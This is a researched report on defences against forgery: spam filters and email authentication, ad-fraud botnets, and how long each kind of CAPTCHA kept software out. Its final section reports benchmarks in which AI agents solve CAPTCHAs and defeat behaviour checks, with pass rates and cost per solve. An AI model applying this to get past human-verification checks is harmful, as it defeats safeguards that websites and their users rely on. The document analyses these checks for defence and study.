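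*Don't Panic (Yet)* also cites a meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay that covers more than 194,000 people in 40 countries. On average, people told true news from false news well, and they doubted true news more often than they believed false news. This is reassuring about gullibility, but liars benefit when people doubt true news.

Context can correct a false claim that a real image is fake. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, a viral claim accused Kamala Harris's team of faking photos of a crowd, citing the lack of a reflection on the side of her plane. As Atlantic Council (2024) points out, thousands of people had been there, journalists had taken their own pictures, and the plane was angled away from the crowd. A private person with the only recording of an event does not have this kind of corroboration.

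The best evidence on what people do when they lose confidence in images comes from a field experiment at the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, described in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026). In early 2025, 17,199 readers took one of two online quizzes. One asked them to pick out synthetic images from pairs of pictures, and the other asked where real news pictures had been taken. Readers got only 28% of the answers right on the first quiz, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

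The image quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and reduced trust in every outlet and platform the researchers asked about, by about 0.05 standard deviations on average. Trust in the *Süddeutsche* fell by only about 0.02 points, from 2.9 on a scale with a maximum of 3. Over the next three days, the quiz group visited the newspaper's site 2.5% more often than the comparison group. Five months later, they were 1.1 percentage points more likely to still subscribe, which cut cancellations by about a third. Campante and colleagues infer that a reliable source can become more valuable even as people trust it slightly less, because trust in the alternatives falls more.

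A follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different sample of 1,683 people, found no effect on concern about misinformation, so the alarm may not last. About 94% of those who took the original quizzes were subscribers, who already trusted the newspaper almost completely. People who get most of their news from strangers' clips have no such source to turn to when they stop believing what they see.

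## Which defences lasted against email spam and advertising fraud?

When readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* lost confidence in images, they could return to a newspaper they trusted. Email users in the early 2000s had nobody to vouch for the messages they received, and companies that bought online advertising had nobody to vouch that a person had watched it. Both groups spent years judging messages and viewers by how genuine they looked, while spammers and fraudsters got better at looking genuine. Both histories are now long enough to show which defences stopped working and which still work.

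### Word filters and the move to pictures

Spammers pay almost nothing for each message, so they can make money even when hardly anyone replies. From about 2002, email programs increasingly relied on statistical filters that learned from messages people had already sorted. Such a filter uses telltale words and technical details, such as the address of the sending computer, to calculate how likely a new message is to be spam, and it improves whenever a user corrects it (Williams, *The Proof-of-Work Spam Filter*).

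Suppose half of all email is spam, and the word "refinance" appears in 20% of spam messages and 1% of wanted ones. A message containing it then has about a 95% chance of being spam. If the message also contains an unrelated word that appears at the same rates, the chance rises to about 99.75%. Because a few words are enough to identify spam, a filter could still catch a spammer who misspelled one of them.

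Around 2005, spammers began putting their words in pictures instead. Filters then had almost no text to score, while recipients could still read the advertisement. As Schneier (2007) puts it in *Image Spam*, "Computers can't see." Some filters also kept fingerprints of known spam, but these were little help. According to SC Media's *2 minutes on…New flood of spam*, spammers added dust spots, changed colours or moved the margins so that no two copies had the same fingerprint.

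The table shows the share of spam that arrived as images, according to the security companies IronPort and Symantec. IronPort's figures come from *Image spam grows to 20 percent of spam* (2006), iTnews' *No slowing growth of image spam in 2006* and Redmond Channel Partner's *Image Attachments for Spam Decline* (2007). Symantec's come from eWeek's *Spam and the Housing Bust*.

| Month | IronPort | Symantec |
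|---|---|---|
| October 2005 | 5% | no figure |
| July 2006 | 21% | no figure |
| January 2007 | 33% | 52% |
| March 2007 | no figure | 37% |
| April 2007 | 33% | 27% |
| May 2007 | no figure | 16% |
| June 2007 | 20% | no figure |

IBM put image spam's peak share at more than 40%, in the winter of 2006 to 2007. The companies' peaks probably differ so much because each company counted only the mail it handled. They agree better on the timing. Image spam took a little over a year to reach its peak and lost most of its share within the next six months, so the trick worked well for about a year and was finished after about two years.

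The rise of image spam coincided with a jump in spam overall. Symantec figures quoted by SC Media show spam growing from under 55% of email in September 2006 to 80% by the end of the year, and experts at the time largely blamed the images. Google's *1 billion messages not served* (2007) also dates the surge to that September but attributes it to botnets, networks of computers that criminals had secretly taken over. The images helped spam get past filters and the botnets made it cheap to send in such quantities, but nobody has separated the two effects.

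Better filters are the likeliest reason for the decline, though a product manager at the security firm Marshal, quoted in techpartner.news' *The end of image spam* (2007), would only call them a possible one. Kaspersky, another security company, describes what spammers tried in early 2007 to keep the method alive: animations, pictures cut into fragments and tilted at different angles, and rare fonts. None of it worked for long. A spammer could distort his picture only as far as a customer could still read it, and software was getting better at reading distorted pictures. (CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out, depend on the same gap between human and machine eyesight.)

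Spammers tried PDF attachments next. Symantec estimated that these made up nearly 20% of spam at their peak in the summer of 2007 and less than 1% by the end of August. Image spam returned briefly, and IBM put it at 13.5% of spam in October 2008 and 13% in April 2009.

Spammers switched to formats that filters could not read, whereas people who now ask for a video call are switching to a format they hope forgers cannot generate. In both cases, the advantage depends on something the other side's software cannot yet do. The spammers' advantage lasted about a year with pictures and a few months at most with PDFs.

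One commenter on Schneier's post had avoided the problem for years by automatically deleting every email that contained an image, unless the sender was on his list of approved contacts. The rule ignored what the image looked like, so distorting the image could not defeat it, but it also deleted legitimate images from strangers.

### A small charge for every email

Another proposal was to make sending itself cost something. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor suggested that a sender's computer should have to solve a puzzle before the recipient would accept a message. The best-known version is Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently. It works as follows:

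1. The sender's computer makes a line of text from the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number.
2. It puts the line through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a string of digits that nobody can predict without running it.
3. If the result does not start with the required number of zeros, the computer changes the arbitrary number and tries again.
4. The recipient's computer runs the function once to check the answer.

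If the hash of a line in the email has to start with 20 binary zeros, the sender needs about a million attempts on average (2²⁰) to find a line that works, and the recipient needs one to check it. Each extra zero doubles the sender's work. Because the line contains the recipient's address, a spammer has to solve a separate puzzle for each person. Someone writing to a friend would not notice the delay, but a spammer writing to a million people would run out of computing time.

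In September 2004, Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*. They first treated the spammer as a business that buys its own computers. A suitable machine cost about a dollar a day to own and run, including electricity and an internet connection. Spammers charged advertisers about 0.005 cents per email at the time, so they needed to send 20,000 a day from each machine to break even. A puzzle that took 4.3 seconds per email would have stopped them.

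But puzzles would also make spam scarcer, and spammers could then charge more. They had once charged 0.1 cents per email. About one in 33,000 recipients bought something, so at that price an advertiser would pay $33 for each sale. Plenty of spam sold things that earned more than that, such as mortgage leads worth $50 each. Laurie and Clayton concluded that an effective puzzle would have to limit each machine to 2,000 emails a day.

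Laurie and Clayton then considered spammers who pay nothing because they use hijacked computers. Cutting spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate email would mean limiting each of a million hijacked machines to 250 messages a day. An average computer sent about 60 emails a day, excluding mailing lists, so both limits seemed high enough for honest senders. To check, they examined one weekday's outgoing mail from about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider.

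| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers hijack a million computers |
|---|---|---|
| Emails allowed per computer per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Puzzle time per email | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Honest senders blocked by a daily limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Honest senders blocked by an hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

The 0.62% allows for spammers buying machines up to four times faster than honest people's. The 1.56% includes no such allowance because hijacked machines are a mixture of ordinary ones. The hourly figures are more realistic because many people switched their computers on shortly before sending their mail, while a hijacked machine could solve puzzles all night. The puzzle would therefore have blocked up to one honest sender in eight and still left some spam profitable. Laurie and Clayton found a gap of four to eight times between what honest senders have to do and what spammers can do, and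 wrote that a workable scheme would need a gap of many orders of magnitude.

In Spence's terms, the puzzle failed because it burdened honest senders, who used their own computers, more than spammers, who used hijacked ones. Dwork herself agreed that hijacked machines had made the idea unusable, according to a post on CircleID. Any defence that relies on a forger's expenses has the same weakness if the forger can steal what he would otherwise have to buy.

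### Reputation and authentication

Cutting off spammers' infrastructure helped only briefly. In November 2008, internet carriers disconnected McColo, a hosting company that many spammers used, and the volume of spam dropped sharply. Google's *2008* (2009) reported soon afterwards that spammers were quickly recovering. Even with the drop, someone without a filter would have received about 45,000 spam messages in 2008, 9,000 more than in 2007.

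Keeping records on senders has lasted much longer. Mail providers give each sending computer or domain (the part of an address after the @) a reputation, based on how much of its earlier mail was spam. According to the CircleID post, most computers on the internet send no mail directly, so when a new one starts, there is a better than 95% chance that it is sending spam. Providers can therefore treat unknown senders with suspicion and trust them more as they behave well. Honest new senders are at a disadvantage because they have no record, like newcomers on Freelancer.com.

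A reputation is useful only if nobody else can borrow it. Email originally let a sender type any address into the "From" line, so a spammer could pose as a bank with a spotless history. Three standards now prevent this, and Mailjet's *Gmail and Yahoo's Email Security Initiatives for 2024* lists them as the core of what large mailbox providers demand:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
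- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) attaches a cryptographic signature to each message, which the recipient's provider checks with a key that the domain's owner has published.
- DMARC ties those checks to the address that the reader sees and lets the owner tell providers what to do with mail that fails them.

Generators have not weakened cryptographic signature checks. A language model can imitate a bank's email perfectly, but it cannot sign the email as the bank without the bank's key.

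For years the authentication standards were voluntary, and many senders ignored them. Google began to require some form of authentication in 2022, and its *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users then fell by 75%. Google and Yahoo tightened their rules together in February 2024. Anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail users must authenticate them, avoid unwanted mail and make it easy to unsubscribe, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Since November 2025, Gmail has rejected more of the mail that breaks the rules.

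Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's results for the first year. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a reduction of 265 billion, and 50% more bulk senders began following good security practices. Valimail sells authentication services, but the figures come from Google.

The 65% fall was in unauthenticated mail, not in spam, and some of that mail came from honest companies that had never set up their servers properly. And 265 billion messages a year is about 0.7 billion a day, while Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day, a figure that HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection* repeats from Google. Spammers can also comply with the rules. They cannot sign mail as a bank, but they can register a domain with a similar name and sign as that. Their mail then passes every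 authentication check, and the provider has to rely on other signs, such as a week-old domain or repeated complaints from recipients. Suped's *What are the recent changes to Google's bulk sender guidelines* explains that the rules also let bulk senders publish the weakest DMARC setting, which asks providers to take no action when mail fails the checks.

Spam still made up 44.99% of email in 2025 (Kaspersky, 2026). In 2006, Kaspersky measured daily shares ranging from 44% to 91%. Most people see very little spam because providers judge the sender as well as the message. Google claims to stop more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If that is right, up to about 15 million such messages a day still reach Gmail users.

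### Expensive adverts and fake viewers

Advertisers had the opposite problem from email users, since they were paying for an audience and needed to know it existed. When someone opens a web page, an automated auction sells the advertising space within milliseconds, and the website earns money for each view. A fraudster who can fake both the page and the visitor gets paid for adverts that nobody saw. Video adverts cost more than still banners, and adverts on connected televisions, which stream programmes over the internet, cost more again. Advertisers paid the higher prices expecting better attention, but those prices also made fraud more profitable.

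Methbot is the best-documented case because a court examined it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018), a group led by Aleksandr Zhukov started it in September 2014. They rented more than 1,900 servers and programmed them to open nearly blank pages falsely labelled as belonging to well-known websites. The servers simulated mouse movements, scrolled, clicked at random and appeared to be logged in to Facebook. Advertisers often refused to pay for a video view unless the person had watched for a reasonable time, so one member of the group told another that videos must be "clicked on and watched for 60-90 seconds". A server could do this thousands of times over for almost nothing, while a person would have to spend at least a minute on each view.

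The security company White Ops exposed the Methbot ad fraud operation in December 2016. Its chief executive attributed the fraudsters' choice of video to price, telling Mobile Marketing Magazine (*White Ops Discovers Most Profitable and Advanced Ad Fraud Operation Ever*) that full-sized video ads on name-brand sites were the most expensive advertising on the internet.

White Ops also greatly overestimated how much money the fraud made. Its estimate of $2.6 million to $5.2 million a day, reported by the security journalist Krebs, assumed more than 300 million fake views at an average of $13 per thousand. The indictment, which draws on the group's own accounts, records 16 million fake views and $56,000 in revenue on one day in October 2016, or about $3.50 per thousand. Advertisers lost just over $7 million in more than two years, a total they would have lost in under three days at the rate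 White Ops estimated. This case is a reason for caution about loss estimates from companies that sell fraud protection. A jury convicted Zhukov in 2021, and he was sentenced to 10 years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison*.

Methbot was vulnerable because its fake viewers ran in data centres. The group leased more than 650,000 internet addresses and falsified public registers to make them look like home connections. A related scheme, 3ve, avoided the problem by using computers in real homes. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*, its operators had access to more than 1.7 million infected computers between December 2015 and October 2018. These computers loaded adverts in hidden browser windows without their owners noticing. Advertisers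 paid more than $29 million, or about $10 million a year, compared with about $3 million a year for Methbot.

Connected television offered still higher prices, at $35 to $65 per thousand views compared with $10 to $15 for ordinary television, according to *Understanding and Combating Ad Fraud in CTV Advertising*, a blog post by the advertising company AlikeAudience. Forgers also had less evidence to fake. Nobody clicks on a television advert, so investigators have fewer traces of human behaviour to examine, according to AdExchanger's *After Methbot conviction, ad industry zeroes in on CTV as fraud hotspot*. Many streaming services also merge programme and advert into one stream on a central server, so a forger could pretend to be such a server and report views on televisions that did not exist.

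At its peak in January 2020, the ICEBUCKET bot impersonated more than 2 million smart-TV viewers in over 30 countries and took money from more than 300 brands, according to Sophos' *Bot creates millions of fake eyeballs to rip off smart-TV advertisers*. PARETO, which White Ops found later that year, shows most clearly how higher prices attract fraud. It infected nearly a million Android phones. Its operators could have used them to fake views of phone adverts, but they made the phones pose as televisions because, according to DIGIT, television adverts often pay substantially more.

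MediaPost's *CTV Fraud Schemes Cost $144 Million In 2021* reports one company's estimate that four television schemes of 2020 and 2021 may have cost between $1 million and $5 million a month. One of them, Multiterra, produced over 3 million fake views a day at its peak. If all those views had sold at $35 per thousand, the scheme would have taken about $3.2 million a month, within the estimated range. At the roughly $3.50 per thousand that Methbot got, it would have taken only about $0.3 million.

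More recent schemes have used real television boxes in people's homes. In July 2025 Google sued the operators of BADBOX 2.0, a botnet that had infected over 10 million cheap Android devices, according to its *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025). The complaint, as reported in The Hacker News' *Google Sues 25 Chinese Entities* (2025), says one group ran the servers, another installed the malware, and a third made "evil twin" copies of legitimate apps to serve adverts. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining botnet*, puts the botnet's output at 5 billion fake ad requests a week.

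On 18 November 2026, HUMAN Security, formerly White Ops, reported a successor to BADBOX 2.0 in *HUMAN Disrupts BADBOX 3.0, an Ad Fraud Operation* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *A new malware network is generating 40 billion fake ad requests*, reports 40 billion requests a day, 56 times the rate of BADBOX 2.0 if the two counts are comparable. Requests are offers of advertising space, and buyers turn most of them down. On the day recorded for Methbot, 442 million requests led to 16 million fake views, about one view per 28 requests.

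Over twelve years, fraudsters have faked viewers with servers in data centres, then hijacked home computers, then phones posing as televisions, and now television boxes. Advertisers can check whether a device has a home address, behaves like a television and plays the whole advert. The infected boxes pass these checks because they are real television devices in people's homes, even though no one is watching.

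### Public lists of authorised sellers

Advertisers' closest equivalent to email authentication is ads.txt, a text file standard that the technical arm of the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), an industry body, introduced in May 2017 in response to fraudulent sales of advertising space. IAB's *Trustworthy Supply Chain* (2017) explains that fraudsters were selling space in the names of well-known websites, which made those sites seem to have far more space for sale than they could possibly have.

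Under the standard, a website publishes a file at a fixed address, such as cnn.com/ads.txt, that lists every company allowed to sell its ad space and the account number each one uses. If someone offers space on CNN through an account that CNN's file does not list, the buyer's software finds no match and declines. Even a perfect copy of CNN's pages does not help a fraudster, because he cannot edit the file on CNN's own website. Methbot and 3ve had both depended on this kind of impersonation, Methbot with over 5,000 false domains and 3ve with more than 86,000.

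Bashir, Arshad and colleagues checked the ads.txt files on about 100,000 popular websites, and later more, from January 2018 to April 2019 (*A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard*). By the end, 62% of the sites that sold adverts by auction had one. The share of sites where every observed sale went through an authorised seller rose from 46% to 77% in a year. Google probably helped, since its buying tools were due by December 2018 to accept only authorised space unless the buyer chose otherwise.

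The study also found gaps:

- Of the sites that sold through Google's exchange, 41% had no file, so buyers had nothing to check.
- Unauthorised sales happened mostly further down the chain, after one company had resold the space to another.
- More than half of the distinct seller names in the files led to no working website, and some were simply misspelled.

Bashir and colleagues could not measure whether fraud fell. They tried to set up a website to test the exchanges, but every exchange they contacted required a site with millions of visitors. One measurement company claimed that ads.txt reduced ad fraud by 10%, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

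Even a complete set of ads.txt files would not stop a large part of the fraud, because the files identify who may sell the ad space but don't show whether a person looked at it. Besides impersonation, the IAB's list of schemes includes buying fake traffic for a real site and building a site only to carry adverts. In both, the seller is who it claims to be. ICEBUCKET invented some 300 publishers, and an invented publisher can publish a correct ads.txt file.

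Trust in a source can also be misplaced, even when the source is certified. Kapko (2026), in *Google shuts down global botnet running on certified Android devices*, reports that Videostrong, a Chinese manufacturer certified by Google, sold more than 1.3 million television boxes with a backdoor for criminals. The boxes passed Google's security tests because the malicious code loaded only after the customer first switched them on. Rijo (2026), in *Google bans Videostrong over backdoor it built into 1.3 million TV boxes*, adds that fraud crews paid for access to them. The certification misled buyers for years, but it gave Google a named company to punish, unlike an anonymous spammer, who finds another hosting company after losing one. Google banned Videostrong and any future subsidiaries from making or selling certified devices.

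### Why a viewer is worse placed than a spam filter

A mail provider handles billions of messages, so its filter may process the same spam a million times in slightly different forms. Thousands of users mark it as spam within hours, and the provider uses their reports to improve the filter. A father who gets a video message that appears to come from his daughter sees it once and has no labelled examples to compare it with. If he wrongly believes it, he may not find out until he has lost money.

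Spam and ad fraud are also profitable only at high volume. Recorded Future (2023), a security firm, makes this point about ad fraud, and high volume often exposes it. The ad fraud operation ICEBUCKET grew to 28% of all the traffic White Ops saw, then shrank dramatically once White Ops began blocking it, as one of the company's executives told VideoWeek. A fraudster who fakes a call to one finance director leaves no such pattern, and the attempt may not resemble anything recorded before.

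Mistakes also do much less harm in email. If a filter lets through one spam message in a thousand, the recipient usually deletes it. Even in 2004, only about one spam message in 33,000 led to a sale. Letting through one in a thousand would be alarming for fake calls that ask for a $1 million transfer.

Social media companies are better placed than individual viewers to use much of what worked for mail providers, because they handle huge numbers of clips, keep account records, and can compare copies of the same video. But they have no equivalent of the domain name. When SPF and DKIM arrived, every email already carried an address that somebody owned, and a few large providers could require senders to prove they owned it. A video that people have downloaded, trimmed and forwarded usually carries no owner's name, and efforts to attach one by signing files at capture began only recently.

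## How long did each kind of CAPTCHA keep machines out?

Websites often use CAPTCHAs, puzzles that are easy for people and hard for software, to check that a visitor is a person before letting them open an account or post a comment. Passing one reveals nothing about the visitor's name or reputation, so the site can rely only on the puzzle's difficulty. Researchers have published attacks on CAPTCHAs, with success rates, for more than twenty years, a longer record than there is for synthetic voices or video.

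### A test built on an unsolved problem

CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford set out the theory in *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security* (2003). They called a problem hard if no existing program could solve a given share of cases within a given time, and if AI researchers agreed that such a program would be difficult to write. Most people can pass a good test, but a program can pass it often only by solving the hard problem.

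Some ciphers similarly depend on factoring being difficult. Cryptographers hope nobody will ever find a fast way to factor large numbers, but von Ahn and his co-authors saw a benefit even in a broken CAPTCHA, because breaking it meant somebody had solved a useful problem in AI. Their argument doesn't imply any particular lifetime for a CAPTCHA, which works only until software can do the task.

They also wanted the code behind a test to be public, so that the only obstacle for a machine was the AI problem. However, a program that can make and mark endless puzzles for visitors can also make practice material for attackers. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built such a program for 20 types of puzzle. A small open model passed 11.4% of the puzzles before training on this kind of material and 71.7% afterwards. Two people who tried the same puzzles passed 94.1%.

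### Dates of use and failure

In the table, a first serious break is the first published attack to succeed more than a third of the time against a version in use. A near-total break is an attack that succeeded about 90% of the time or more against a leading version. The last two columns show calendar years from first use.

| Kind of puzzle | In use from | First serious break | Near-total break | Years to first break | Years to near-total break |
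|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 1997 | 2003 (92%) | 2014 (99.8%) | 6 | 17 |
| Audio | about 2006 | 2008 (up to 71%) | 2019 (about 90%) | 2 | 13 |
| Image grids | 2014 | 2016 (about 70%) | 2024 (100%) | 2 | 10 |
| Logic puzzles | about 2018 | 2021 (88%) | early 2026 (80–100%, some types only) | 3 | 8 |
| New interactive puzzles | February 2026 (published) | September 2026 (54.5%, on 15 of 27 types) | none by December 2026 | under 1 | – |

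The search engine AltaVista began using distorted text in 1997. In 2003, software by Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik read 92% of a simple version that Yahoo used. Websites responded by warping and crowding the letters further, and the format survived another decade. In 2014 Google reported that software could read even its hardest distorted text 99.8% of the time. By June 2026 the task no longer required special software. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) found that four general-purpose models transcribed distorted text correctly every time.

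Audio puzzles, in which the visitor types spoken letters or digits heard through noise, exist for people who cannot see the pictures. In 2008 software from a team that included von Ahn solved up to 71% of them, and by 2019 software from researchers at the University of Maryland passed Google's about 90% of the time. An attacker could choose whichever version was easier, so a weak audio puzzle also weakened the protection from the visual one beside it.

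In 2014, Google moved from text to image grids, which ask visitors to pick out every square with a bus or a traffic light. Software from researchers at Columbia University passed about 70% of them in 2016. In 2024, software from a team at ETH Zurich got through 100% of the time, though sometimes only after several grids. It needed about as many grids as people did.

Logic puzzles, such as rotating one object to match another, added a reasoning step. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, was an early user, and in 2021 researchers broke its version 88% of the time. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes each of these changes as a response to progress in machine perception or reasoning, which forced websites to keep redesigning their puzzles.

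The time to a near-total break falls steadily, from 17 years to 8, but the trend is less solid than it looks. A puzzle introduced in 2018 could not have lasted 17 years by 2026, so any newer kind that has already been broken must show a short time. Distorted text also lasted partly because designers kept making it harder, while Yahoo's simple version was broken within about three years. The dates come from published research, and criminals may have broken some kinds earlier. The time to a first serious break is more consistent, at two or three years for every established kind after text.

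### Puzzles for the age of AI agents

The newest attackers are agents, general-purpose AI models that look at a web page and then click, type and drag as a person would. In 2025 researchers tested a solver called Halligan on 26 types of puzzle (Zhang, Fan and colleagues), and Liu and colleagues cite that work as evidence that such models can handle varied puzzles without separate training for each. Open CaptchaWorld, a benchmark published in May 2025, tests agents on 20 types of puzzle. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people passed 93.3% of the puzzles, and *CaptchaMind* (2026) reports that the best agents passed only about 40%.

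Liu and colleagues found that by early 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed every "Select Animal" puzzle and 80 to 90% of "Bingo" puzzles, which involve swapping two squares to complete a line.

Some of the other types kept machines out longer than these two. CaptchaArena uses the same 20 types, and in September 2026 the best commercial model tested on it, Gemini 3.5 Flash, averaged 69.2%. It passed 93.5% of the Bingo puzzles but only 22.5% of the puzzles that ask for the total shown on several dice. People scored 83% on the dice puzzles.

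People passed 65.5% of CaptchaArena's image grids, and GPT-5.4 passed 64%. A test can't separate people from software if both pass it equally often, no matter how hard it is.

Song and colleagues tested whether agents would do as well on pages closer to real ones. Their benchmark, Humanity's Last Line of Verification (HLL), covers ten types of puzzle. On clean pages, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and GPT-5.4 70%. They then added distracting content to the page, made the puzzles harder, or checked that the clicks and drags looked like a genuine attempt. Some changes applied to only some types, so each cell in the table compares the clean-page score on the same types (left) with the score after the change.

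| Change | Puzzle types | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluttered page | 10 | 90% → 79% | 74% → 66% | 70% → 70% |
| Harder puzzles | 5 | 98% → 62% | 74% → 24% | 79% → 37% |
| Behaviour checked | 8 | 88% → 24% | 71% → 45% | 66% → 26% |

Clutter lowered the three models' scores the least. Harder puzzles lowered scores most for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and the behaviour check lowered them most for Claude Opus 4.6. The protection from checking behaviour shrank within months. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 passed 80% of HLL's behaviour-checked puzzles, compared with a best score of 45% in June. The two tests are not strictly comparable, since the later one covered nine puzzle types and used different software to connect the model to the page. GPT-5.5's score ranged from 27% to 80% depending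 on that software.

### Did the new puzzles hold?

In February 2026 Liu and colleagues published 27 new types of puzzle designed to defeat agents, such as counting the holes in an object or following a shape that is visible only when it moves. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, and GPT-5.2, the best agent, solved 5.9%. The other five models solved between 0.9% and 3.2%.

Some of that gap was by design, because Liu and colleagues kept a type of puzzle only if Gemini 3 Flash passed fewer than 30% of a trial set and people passed more than 90%. The result shows that people could still find tasks that the models of early 2026 failed, but it gives no reason to expect later models to fail them.

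By September 2026 the gap had partly closed. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), from a team at Ant Group, gives a pass rate of 54.5% for a model trained to operate computers, compared with 20.4% for the best general-purpose model tested. The team used only 15 of the 27 types, so the score on the full set could be lower if the other 12 are harder. Neither team tested the strongest models of late 2026 on these puzzles.

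Those models did take a similar test in November. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on 125 interactive tasks about space and movement, such as getting a sofa round the corner of a corridor. People passed 94.1% of them, GPT-6 Astra passed 74.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 65.3%. In a smaller run, with one version of each task, GPT-6 Astra passed 83.2% when allowed to reason for as long as it could. When the February puzzles first appeared nine months earlier, the best agent passed only 5.9% of them.

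A website that used TuringSpace tasks and required three correct answers in a row would still admit GPT-6 Astra more than half the time, and it would turn away about one person in seven. Each task came in three versions. The model solved all three for 58.4% of the tasks, and people did so for 84.8%.

People still do far better than software on a few kinds of puzzle. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues hid words, objects and human actions in moving dots, so that no single frame reveals the answer. People chose the right answer from six options 99.6% of the time. The best agent in a live browser did so 20.8% of the time, slightly above the 16.7% expected from guessing. Models that received ten frames a second, with no browser to operate, also scored at most 21%, so difficulty using the page does not fully explain the agents' failures. All these models date from spring 2026 or earlier.

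*GestaltBench* (November 2026) tested how well models recognise a whole picture from scattered parts. On two families of puzzle, people recognised the hidden image about 80% of the time, and the best models less than 10%. About one person in five would still fail a CAPTCHA built from these puzzles. On another family, the best model scored 88% and people scored 71%.

### What it costs to get past a CAPTCHA

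An attacker who can retry cares about the cost of each success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the pass rate. A high pass rate in a laboratory is therefore not enough to judge how much protection a website has lost. If an attempt costs a hundredth of a cent, an attacker whose program passes 1% of the time pays one cent per success and may do a lot of damage. If an attempt costs $10, an attacker whose program passes 90% of the time pays about $11 per success, too much for sending spam.

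Gemini 3 Flash was more dangerous to a website than the stronger GPT-5.2, because it solved puzzles at less than a hundredth of the price each. This weakens Liu and colleagues' argument that cost protects their puzzles, which they base on the $3,122 cost of GPT-5.2's run. GPT-5.2's score on every puzzle type is a multiple of 20%, which fits the smaller test set of 135 puzzles, five per type. If it ran on that set, it solved eight, at about $390 each. Gemini 3 Flash attempted all 519 puzzles for $6.50 and appears to have solved 14, or one for every 46 cents.

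Long solving times also slowed attackers. Liu and colleagues report that models set to reason at length took 16 to 77 minutes on a single complex puzzle, while people took 31 seconds on average. GPT-5.5 averaged under two minutes per puzzle on the October test, but that test used different puzzles.

Websites can also make guessing less likely to succeed. A program that clicks at random, without paying for AI, passes the moving-dots test one time in six. If the site asks for three correct answers in a row, that program passes one time in 216, while people who are right 99.6% of the time still pass nearly 99% of the time. This works only against software that guesses, so the same rule does little against GPT-6 Astra on TuringSpace.

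Attackers can get past a CAPTCHA without AI by paying people to solve it. In 2010, Marti Motoyama and colleagues studied companies that forwarded puzzles to low-paid workers and sold the answers for about a dollar per thousand, or a tenth of a cent each. A spammer could have bought an answer at that price even if no machine could solve the puzzle. At the 0.005 cents per email that spammers charged in 2004, 20 messages from a new account would have covered the price.

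Like the cost of making a fake video, that price deterred only schemes that earned less per puzzle than the price of each solution. Human solvers are less of a threat to trust in a voice or a face, because a hired stranger can prove he is human but cannot easily pass for a specific person.

### Scoring the visitor instead of the answer

After Google redesigned its CAPTCHA in 2014, most visitors only had to tick a box marked "I'm not a robot". Software assessed them in the background and showed a puzzle to those it flagged as possible bots. In 2018 Google offered a version with no puzzle, which scores each visit from 0 (probably a bot) to 1 (probably a person) and leaves the website to decide how to handle low scores. In 2022 Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites, introduced a replacement for CAPTCHAs that checks the visitor's browser and rarely asks for any action.

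Such systems draw on three kinds of evidence:

- Behaviour, such as how the pointer moves and how long each action takes.
- History, such as cookies that show the same browser has visited before.
- The device and its software, and whether they are what they claim to be.

The ETH Zurich team that passed every image grid in 2024 also found signs that Google's system relied heavily on cookies and browsing history. Hidden checks like these are one reason laboratory pass rates probably overstate how easily a program gets into a real site. Zhang, Fan and colleagues ran all their puzzles on pages they hosted themselves, and their programs did not produce the continuous pointer movement that some real systems examine.

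Even on a laboratory page, a correct answer could fail if the behaviour looked wrong. With one of the control programs that Song and colleagues tested in October, GPT-5.5 gave the correct answer but failed the behaviour check on 13 of 90 puzzles. But software can learn to imitate human behaviour, and the rise from 45% to 80% between June and October suggests that behaviour checks may keep machines out no longer than the puzzles did.

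Checks based on browsing history or the device work differently from puzzles, because they tie a visit to something with a past or an owner. A browser with years of ordinary use is like a mail server with a good record, which email providers learned to trust. Apple went further in 2022, when it let iPhones and Macs send websites a cryptographic token showing that the visit came from a genuine Apple device, without revealing whose it was. Getting better at solving puzzles does not help an attacker forge that token.

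An attacker can still use a real device, as advertising fraudsters did with infected television boxes. The checks are also more likely to give a puzzle to, or refuse, honest people with little history, such as someone who deletes cookies, borrows a library computer or has just bought a first phone.

Agents also make it less useful to ask whether a visitor is a human or a machine. Some agents now visit websites to run errands for real customers, such as booking a table or downloading an invoice, and Song and colleagues treat the CAPTCHA as an obstacle to this work. A shop may want to admit a customer's agent and keep out a reseller's agent that is buying up all the stock. No puzzle can tell them apart, since both are machines and may run on the same model, so the shop needs to know whom each agent is acting for.

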